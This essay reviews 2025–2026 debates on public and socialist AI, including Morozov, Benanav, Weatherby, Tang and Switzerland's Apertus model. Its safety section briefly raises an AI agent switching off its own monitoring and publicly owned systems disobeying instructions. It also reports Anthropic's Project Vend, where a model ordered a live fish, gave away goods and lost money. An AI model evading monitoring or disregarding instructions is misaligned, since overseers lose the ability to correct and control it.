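Winograd writes that, given the governments the world now has, putting AI under their control may not be an improvement. West and Kak worry that it would change too little. Companies dominate the research agenda and the benchmarks, so they define what counts as progress, and many public AI plans either serve defence or make only minor changes to what industry is already doing. West and Kak are also sceptical of offering the teachers, nurses and tenants whom AI affects "a seat at the table", because when companies hold nearly all the power, these participants mostly lend legitimacy to decisions that others have made.

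Both sides can now cite the Swiss national model, Apertus, in their arguments. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS (2026) describes it as one of the world's largest fully open language models. The training text covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh, according to Hack Apertus, a series of programming events built around the model.

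Within weeks of Apertus's release, some users were calling it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* By September 2026 it had passed four million downloads and was closing the gap with its rivals, though it remained weak on key tasks. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says that version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can handle more than text. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that a local company adapted the smaller version for the canton of Ticino's in-house translation.

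Four million is small compared with the 2.2 billion downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, though that study covered a different period and a download is not the same as a user. Still, Schneier and Sanders were right that public institutions could build a working model and be far more open about it than Meta was. Apertus is weaker evidence for their claim that such a model would be accountable to the public, because being able to find out what went into it doesn't give Swiss citizens a vote on the next version.

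West and Kak could point out that Swissinfo judges Apertus largely by how far it trails commercial models, in a race whose terms the companies set. Trailing matters less in Ticino, because a canton only needs a translator good enough for its own documents. Universities developed Apertus, which gives some protection against the bad government Winograd worries about. Anyone may keep using a copy if a later government abandons the project, though a bad government may use one too.

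### The money behind the models

Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes on technology and finance, thinks any public alternative will have to fight Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley. Inflated valuations let start-ups use investors' money to crush competitors and pressure governments, and let investors sell at a profit. He would tax this kind of wealth aggressively, or have the tax authority set its value. He would also reverse the 1979 rule change that allowed American pension funds to put more money into venture capital. After the change, the industry grew from at most $200 million to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s.

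For the public side, Ongweso borrows the law professor Saule Omarova's plan for a National Investment Authority. It would invest public money in public projects, and could take stakes in failing companies and restructure them to suit a public strategy. He hopes such a body might one day take over computing infrastructure and either run it publicly or wind it down.

The plan is the most detailed in the forum, but its tax on venture capital may be misdirected. By Ongweso's own figures, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon spent twice as much on AI start-ups as venture capitalists did in 2023, and the tax would not apply to the three companies' money. The investment authority looks more useful, since it would at least give public projects a budget.

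Morozov calls new funding mechanisms and transparent infrastructure important, but says it is more fundamental to ask what people want to accomplish when they use technology to enhance intelligence. That may be the deeper question, but a society that controls no computers might be unable to try out even an excellent answer.

### Refusal, reform and the writers' strike

Brian Merchant, a journalist and historian of the Luddites, looks to an argument from 1811 for a way to get there. The Luddites were English clothworkers who attacked the machines that factory owners were using to undercut their wages. John Booth, an apprentice saddlemaker, told the Luddite leader George Mellor that machinery might be a blessing "if society were differently constituted". Mellor replied "If, if, if!" and asked what use such sermons were to starving men. Merchant admits the account is surely embellished. Like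 Booth, Morozov has an attractive picture of what technology could be but no society in which to build it.

Merchant's example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The Writers Guild of America refused to let studios generate scripts with AI, and according to Merchant, its members won the right to use AI as they saw fit in their own work. He sees this as the seed of a project in which workers control how a technology enters their jobs. Since it began with a refusal, the distinction between realists and refuseniks may be less sharp than Morozov made it.

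As Merchant says, the guild is unusually powerful, and many illustrators and copywriters are freelancers with no such union. The contract also ran for only three years, so the writers had to defend the clause again in 2026. Even so, this is the forum's clearest case of people taking some control over AI from the companies that wanted to use it on them. The writers did this through an ordinary labour dispute, whereas Morozov had written that any break with the Efficiency Lobby must be national or regional. In his reply, he mentions empowering workers only as one of the useful structural reforms that do not go deep enough.

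Merchant adds that democratising a technology must include access to "a kill switch", because people might decide that generative AI is too wasteful or too damaging to keep. A kill switch would be hard to apply to the open models that Schneier and Sanders recommend, because a government can close a company's service but can't recall four million downloads.

In Boston Review, the writer and former software engineer Wendy Liu asks whose values an AI system will reflect. Her example is a sales bot that pushes customers to spend more because a company wants more money, which has nothing to do with intelligence. Enthusiasts such as the investor Marc Andreessen talk as though everyone wanted the same things and AI would just deliver them sooner, but someone cleaning data for very low wages may not want what a billionaire wants. Liu called the AI of 2024 "fairly prosaic and mundane", which is hard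 to say of models that can do a day's work on their own. Her argument doesn't depend on that description, though, and a more capable sales bot would make the question of values more pressing.

### Taiwan, India and "rebranded" capitalism

Of the forum's respondents, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, challenges Morozov's history most directly. She argues that the military-industrial network he blames also produced personal computing and the internet. Her hero, J. C. R. Licklider, ran a computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The Lost Dao*, a chapter of *Plurality*, a book Tang wrote with E. Glen Weyl, explains that Licklider paid for "time-sharing" projects, which let several people work directly on one large computer, and that the five universities he supported became the core of academic computer science.

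Tang argues that the trouble began when opposition to the Vietnam War led Congress to stop the military from funding basic research. ARPA turned to weapons performance, and the government left computer networks to corporate monopolies. On this account, the protesters helped bring about the narrow, efficiency-minded research that Morozov deplores. The explanation is incomplete, because the General Problem Solver dates from 1957, well before the protests. But it is a serious objection to blaming military funding, and Morozov does not answer it.

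Morozov does answer Tang's examples from Asia. She praises the American W. Edwards Deming, who taught Japanese manufacturers that workers who understand the whole production process can keep improving it. Morozov replies that the factories were still hierarchical, mostly authoritarian workplaces that pursued higher productivity. Tang also cites Agri Stack, part of the publicly funded digital infrastructure called India Stack, which she says has brought public services and payments to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts. Morozov thinks it mainly serves Indian capitalists who would rather not pay tribute to Silicon Valley. He is "deeply skeptical" but allows that time will tell.

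He gives no evidence about who has gained from India Stack, and both of them could be right. A farmer can receive a payment she could not receive before while a domestic company makes money from it. Tang counts that as progress, but Morozov does not because he wants technology to be entirely outside "the logic of capital accumulation". Almost no existing technology meets that standard.

The two met in February 2025 at Stanford's *The AI We Deserve* (2025), where Winograd joined them and Merchant moderated. Ruth, who was in the audience, wrote in *The AI We Deserve?* that she admired the counter-history but thought it risked romanticising utopias without asking why they had failed or stayed marginal. She gave an uncomfortable example from Winograd's own side, his student Larry Page, who took Winograd's ideas about serving human users and built Google.

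### What the forum said about safety

None of the ten respondents was an AI safety researcher, and they mentioned the subject only in passing. Eno objects to Andreessen's sneer at "safety-ism" and wishes there had been more "safety-ists" when companies were writing the algorithms for social media. He is thinking of products that hurt people even when they do what their owners intend. Tang names the fear of existential risk and social justice politics as the two main checks on corporate AI in the West. She calls the fear a "secular eschatology", a nonreligious doctrine of the end of the world, but does not say whether the fear is mistaken.

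Winograd comes closest to the technical problem when he writes that there is no simple mechanism for aligning AI with human values. In his 2025 slides he went further, calling it naive to assume that general human values exist and that someone can put them into words. He prefers guardrails against particular kinds of response.

He is probably right that nobody can write such a list, but this is a reason to worry more about capable systems. A machine that pursues an incomplete description of what people want may do damage that its designers never thought to forbid. Many failures are also much simpler. People don't need a theory of human values to see that an AI agent should not switch off its own monitoring.

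In the same talk, Winograd said that the quarrel between AI's "boosters" and "doomers" distracts from present harms such as surveillance and lost trust. He told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that what machines take over depends on what people allow, since machines "don't have armies". But Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a company or a country may not feel free to refuse if its rivals are handing more and more over to machines.

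A safety researcher might have asked everyone in the forum what happens when a publicly owned system doesn't follow its instructions. Public ownership changes who gives the instructions, but it doesn't make the system more likely to follow them. Tang, at least, has since moved towards the subject. In a talk at Oxford, Tang (2026) proposed judging "Civic AI" by whether it increases a community's capacity to care for itself and for others, which is close to what Winograd had asked for. By August she was presenting a project called Reverse Alignment, according to archive.tw (2026).

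### A "non-AI project"

In his reply, Morozov calls for a "non-AI project" rather than a better kind of AI. The project would use some of the technologies now found in AI, together with other social and cultural resources, to develop people's moral reasoning, political imagination and appreciation of beauty. He is tired of attaching adjectives such as "democratic" and "socialist" to AI, and says that making it more democratic is not the task.

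This is surprising, because in his Boston Review essay "The AI We Deserve" Morozov had called for redirecting generative AI towards public infrastructure. The two aims can just about be reconciled. He had also warned in the essay that stopping at language models would be shortsighted, so a shared library of stories for language learners could be one small part of a larger project that need not be called AI.

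Morozov's essay and reply are less consistent on what to do before radical political change. In the essay he saw "immense value" in prototypes and institutional reforms that show technology can work outside the market. In the reply he says that without a radical political project its potential is "unrealized and unrealizable", and he dismisses digital infrastructure that is merely "more nationally flavored". Apertus would count as a promising prototype by the essay's standard, but as merely Swiss-flavoured infrastructure by the reply's.

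Winograd asked what the radical political project of our time would be. Morozov answers that it would resemble the Latin American efforts of the 1970s, which drew on dependency theory, the view that poor countries stay poor because of the terms of their ties to rich ones. Each country, or sometimes a region, would seek a noncapitalist way to develop its whole society as well as its technology. He concedes that what to do about the United States is "no easy question", which leaves a large gap in his answer because several of the leading AI companies are American.

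Morozov also left himself open to a criticism he would soon make of socialists. According to The Ideas Letter's summary of his later essay, he accused them of treating AI as a tool they could simply redirect, when it actively shapes what people value and what they can do.

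## The debate on socialism and AI, 2025–2026

Morozov's charge that socialists treat technology as a tool that only needs better owners fits his own earlier work rather well. In 2019 he wanted the left to take over Silicon Valley's data systems and use them for planning. By the end of 2025 he was criticising another socialist, Aaron Benanav, for a more careful version of the same idea. Benanav replied by asking who would pay for Morozov's alternative.

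### Digital socialism, and why he gave it up

In the 1920s and 1930s the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that socialist planning would fail because planners without market prices could not keep track of what people wanted or what was running short. Morozov reopened this dispute, known as the Socialist Calculation Debate, in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (New Left Review, 2019). He argued that Amazon and similar companies already learn a great deal from data about what people want, and that a society that owned this "feedback infrastructure" could rely much less on markets to coordinate itself.

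He suggested using it to match people who have problems to people who can solve them, as hackathons do on a small scale, and to distribute scarce things without prices, as some systems already do with donated organs. He borrowed a scheme for planning the economy from the American economist Daniel Saros. Before each production cycle, consumers would rank what they wanted in an online catalogue, and worker-run enterprises would plan their output from the rankings. People who forecast their needs accurately would earn a bonus. *From critique of economics to the primacy of social struggles* objects that Morozov's "non-markets" are really markets in the sense of neoclassical economics. Saros's catalogue partly supports this objection, since shoppers compare rated products and pay for them.

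In 2019, Morozov had a centralised view of AI. In a Berlin speech that October, published in Eurozine as *Digital socialism*, he called AI "almost a classical public good" that a society should develop once and then share. He said ten companies were teaching their machines the same skills, and estimated that about 90 per cent of the spending was wasted. Under his plan, big companies would pay the most for access and activists might pay nothing.

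He soon changed his mind. "By 2020, the scales had fallen," Morozov writes in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, his last contribution to the later exchange. He had come to think that, more than planning tools, socialists lacked an account of how institutions could develop people's abilities, as opposed to sharing out goods and burdens. He adds that he eventually solved many of the planning puzzles, but that the solutions, which he does not describe, mattered less than he had hoped.

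### An economy with several goals

Benanav, who teaches at Cornell and wrote *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), published his model in two New Left Review essays in the summer of 2025. He argues that capitalism maximises profit and that Soviet-style socialism maximised output. He wants an economy that can pursue sustainability, good work, care and free time together without reducing them to one number.

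The model has two digital currencies, which he explains again in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, in The Ideas Letter. People would receive credits to spend on consumption, while firms would pay for supplies and running costs in points. Nobody could turn points into personal income, and firms could not save them to finance their own expansion, so success in the market would no longer give firms control over future investment. Investment Boards would have that control and would choose among proposals from firms. The boards would be made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. A public statistical system called the Data Matrix would forecast the consequences of each choice but would not make the decisions.

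Alongside all this, a publicly funded Free Sector would let artists, movements and associations try out ideas without having to justify them in advance.

### "Socialism After AI"

Morozov criticised the model in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. The closing note of the Spanish translation, *El socialismo después de la IA* (2026), dates the original to 11 December 2025.

Morozov thinks Benanav treats technology as neutral equipment that carries out decisions made elsewhere. But language models have many decisions built in. For example, a company chose to make its model talk like a person instead of working like a library, and that choice encourages users to become attached to it. If a board ordered AI systems to be fair by an agreed measure, protect privacy, save energy and promote well-being, Morozov says the result would be "woke AI by democratic mandate", and people would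 still feel that somebody had designed it without consulting them.

Morozov's main argument is that people work out what they value in a technology by living with it. Nobody voted to make chatting with bots part of everyday life, and nobody worked out beforehand what it would do to teaching, authorship or intimacy. By using the tools, teachers find out which ones help pupils learn and which help them cheat, and they may change their minds about what counts as cheating. A board that sets its criteria first therefore relies on values that the technology is about to change.

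Morozov would prefer many municipal, cooperative and movement-based projects, each with its own priorities. In one of his examples, a city could run open models trained on its public documents and on what local people know. Its schools, clinics and housing offices would use them, and residents would write the rules. In another, archivists and artists could work together to make models for endangered languages, using materials that matter to their speakers.

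Morozov calls this approach "socialist baroque". He takes the term from the philosopher Bolívar Echeverría, for whom a baroque attitude means accepting that modern life is here to stay while bending its rules. The purpose is what he calls worldmaking, which means using technology to create new abilities, desires and ways of living. He thinks entrepreneurs already do this for profit and that socialists need a way to do it together.

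The argument about values is persuasive, but it is broader than Morozov needs. If nobody can judge a technology from a stable position, neither can the residents who write the rules for the city's model. Morozov also sets a criterion of his own in advance when he says that AI should enlarge what people can do and be, and that a tool that makes them passive consumers should score poorly. An Investment Board could adopt that criterion immediately.

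His advice to "try, fail, and try again" also suits some projects better than others. A school can drop a bad homework helper after a term, but a housing office that relies on a bad model may evict people before anyone notices the problem. Morozov says that the safety layers in commercial models encode a particular sense of what is "sayable, polite, or risky". That describes a chatbot's refusal to swear better than its refusal to help write malware, which is not a matter of manners. A cooperative with its own model would have to decide how to handle such requests, probably with fewer staff than Anthropic has.

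### Thirty million points

Benanav's rebuttal, a response by Leif Weatherby, and Morozov's reply appeared together in Issue 57 of The Ideas Letter. The magazine's Leonard Benardo had announced Issue 55 for 8 January, so the exchange dates from early 2026.

Benanav denies that AI is special. He argues that railways, electricity and the internet also attracted huge investment before anyone knew what they were for, and that having a child or moving to another country changes a person's values too. He says his boards would choose between rival projects rather than enforce a fixed list of values, and that people would work out what they valued partly by arguing over the choice and living with the results.

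Benanav also says that most experiments would never come before a board. In his example, a school can freely try out existing AI tools using its own staff time and operating budget. But a new application tailored to the district's curriculum, with the hardware and technical staff to run it everywhere, would cost 20 to 30 million points, and the whole education sector has only 100 million a year to invest. Three such projects could use up nearly all of that, so funding one means turning down something else. Benanav asks who would decide, and finds no answer in Morozov.

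The example is well chosen, because Morozov's city model for schools, clinics and housing offices is this sort of project. His language archive may not be. If the archivists can adapt an existing open model, as the Swiss canton of Ticino did for its translations, the cost could fit within an ordinary budget and no board would need to approve it. How much scarcity limits a project depends a good deal on whether it has to train a model or only adapt one.

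Benanav also argues that small experiments don't produce large changes by themselves. Greening an economy means changing power stations, transport, housing and farming together, since electric buses are of limited use if the grid still runs on coal. His model therefore includes committees that coordinate investment across industries under renewable five-year mandates. Morozov proposes nothing comparable, although he says his experiments should happen "at scale, with real resources".

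### Agents and productivity

Benanav weakens his case by relying on AI's poor performance. He writes that companies keep announcing AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks, but that these "remain undelivered". This was already out of date, since in the same issue Morozov describes people using Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes working software from plain instructions. By October 2026, when OpenAI staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the March figure as 23%.

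AI agents still perform unevenly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

His other complaint, that productivity gains are hard to demonstrate outside narrow applications, has held up better. Programming is the obvious exception. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in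 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%.

Benanav would be unwise to base his argument on these figures, which may be quite different in two years, and he doesn't need to. Better AI agents would make it more urgent to decide who gets chips and electricity, because more people would want them.

### Replacing the boss

Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks both men have overlooked what AI is for. In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, he traces its purpose to the mathematics of optimisation, which is used to find the best option under a set of constraints. George Dantzig and others developed these methods in the 1940s, and economists came to describe rational people as doing much the same thing. On this view of capitalism, an executive takes in information and picks whatever maximises profit.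 Weatherby concludes that the chief executive's job is the logical one for AI to take, even though companies are using AI to control the people further down.

He is describing a tendency and says he is not proposing a policy: "Should we do this? Probably not." Herzog (2026) made a similar suggestion that February in *A modest proposal for the use of AI*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber whose title is borrowed from Swift's satire.

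Weatherby's main example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine. The model ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation as marketing and lost money. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive. Results improved, though the company said this was perhaps "in spite of the CEO", and the two models had late-night conversations about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the arrangement worked badly because the same basic model played both roles. This is a good reason to be wary of letting one AI system supervise another, but Weatherby passes over it rather quickly to reach his point about executives.

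Morozov replies that he will believe in automated chief executives when an AI system sweet-talks Saudi Arabia's rulers into a billion-dollar cheque. He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by telling stories about the future, and that management is the smallest part of their job. He is probably right about those two, but plenty of companies have bosses whose work is less glamorous. The larger difficulty for a socialist is that shareholders could replace a chief executive with software and still demand the same profits.

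Weatherby quotes the machine learning researcher Ben Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off". A machine can find the cheapest way to heat a school, but it cannot work out how much warmth is worth giving up for an extra teacher. Weatherby accepts Benanav's position that any economy with more than one goal will have to settle such trade-offs politically. He also thinks Morozov's collectively governed AI sounds suspiciously like Benanav's democratic board, "just imagined as generated from below".

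### Mars and the light switch

In his reply, Morozov says he never made the charge that Benanav answers, that the boards hold back innovation. His complaint, he says, was about alienation, the feeling people have when a distant committee hands them ready-made values. This is only partly fair to Benanav, because Morozov had also written in "Socialism After AI" that the model "steers (democratically) rather than invents", which most readers would take as a remark about innovation.

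Morozov rightly points out that Benanav's rebuttal never mentions the Free Sector, which was supposed to be the source of new values. He also doubts that firms with strict budgets could treat care as a goal in its own right. He says they would pursue care and sustainability efficiently, so efficiency would still come first. But a nursing home that ignores its costs may run out of money for nurses, and Morozov does not say how it should decide what to spend.

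Most of the reply is about desire. Morozov argues that capitalism's cleverer defenders long ago stopped claiming that markets are the most efficient way to allocate goods. He cites *The Market as a Creative Process* (1991), in which the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". In this view, the market lets people discover what they want by trying things out under general rules. Even an all-knowing and benevolent planner could not supply what nobody has yet imagined.

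If this is how markets win people's loyalty, it no longer matters much whether socialists can prove that planning is efficient. Morozov thinks generative AI makes the market's promise feel real. Someone who builds a prototype with Claude Code does serious work within real limits and also experiences inventing something, as he did with his language app. Benanav offers people meetings instead, and Morozov suspects that most would rather colonise Mars than deliberate over which light to switch off at home.

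The joke works, and Benanav does say little about why anyone would fight for his system. But Morozov offers no evidence that people support capitalism because it lets them create themselves, and many may simply need the wages. He also does not consider that some people want fewer upheavals, whereas Benanav at least mentions the public's weariness with Silicon Valley's experiments after a decade of social media.

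Morozov also accuses Benanav of having no political strategy. Benanav has since supplied one for the think tank Autonomy. The summary of Benanav (2026) in *Beyond capitalism*, dated 21 May, describes a sequence of major reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make room for the next. This strategy may not make the system lovable, as Morozov wanted, but Morozov has not set out a comparable route himself. He admits that Benanav wants blueprints and that he has "handed him a mood board". He says he chose not to draw blueprints because no design for an institution can explain why people would want to live in it.

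### Does this answer the scarcity objection?

Morozov's direct answer is that what people count as scarce, as a resource, or as a competing use depends on their society and changes over time. Sometimes, he argues, the radical thing to do is to create a situation in which the old dilemma disappears. The argument has some merit, since a society whose companies shared their models would not have to train near-identical ones several times, and much of the apparent shortage of computing power would go away.

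Some scarcity would remain even if people changed what they count as scarce, because a clinic and a chatbot company cannot run different programs on the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists capital spending plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but much of it buys chips, buildings and power supplies that nobody else can then use.

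Morozov could reply that a society that finds $740 billion in a year is hardly short of resources, and that if a city cannot afford its own model, the reason is who controls the money. This is a good point, but it still leaves Benanav's question. Somebody would have to redirect the money and choose between the city model, the endangered languages, and insulation for the schools.

Morozov had a better answer in 2019, when he proposed that society should develop AI once and share it. Combined with his later ideas, this would mean a few expensive public models and many cheap local adaptations, most of which would need no one's permission. This would answer much of the scarcity objection, but some central body would still have to decide what went into the shared models and when to stop paying for bigger ones. That body would look a lot like an Investment Board. Morozov is right that Benanav has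 not made his socialism attractive, but Benanav has the stronger argument on scarcity.

### Sovereign AI

Governments have meanwhile been spending public money on AI in the name of "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI capabilities instead of relying on foreign companies. In his reply to the Boston Review forum, Morozov complained about digital infrastructure that is merely "more nationally flavored", and his complaint would apply to much of this spending.

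The label "sovereign AI" may not even be accurate. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, Benaich (2025) used the example of the United Arab Emirates, which is spending $20 billion on a data centre project with OpenAI. The project depends entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure, though its backers present it as a sovereign capability. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, called the reality "closer to digital colonialism". The $20 billion is also less than a tenth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

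Full independence in AI may be impossible. Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate entirely from the international research, supply chains and data on which AI rests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites scholars who call total AI sovereignty an illusion, in some cases because it confuses control over objects with real capability. In "Socialism After AI", Morozov argues that Google owed its rise partly to American control over communications infrastructure. Buying a data centre does not give a country that kind of power, so he would presumably agree that control over objects is not the same as real capability.

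The same dependence would affect the projects he favours. A city that trained a model on its own documents, under rules its residents had written, would probably still run it on American-designed chips. The scholars cited by Carnegie suggest aiming instead for resilience, the ability to withstand a shock from outside. A city can achieve some resilience by downloading its model and owning the machines that run it. It can then keep its clinics and housing offices running if a foreign supplier cuts it off, at least until the hardware wears out.
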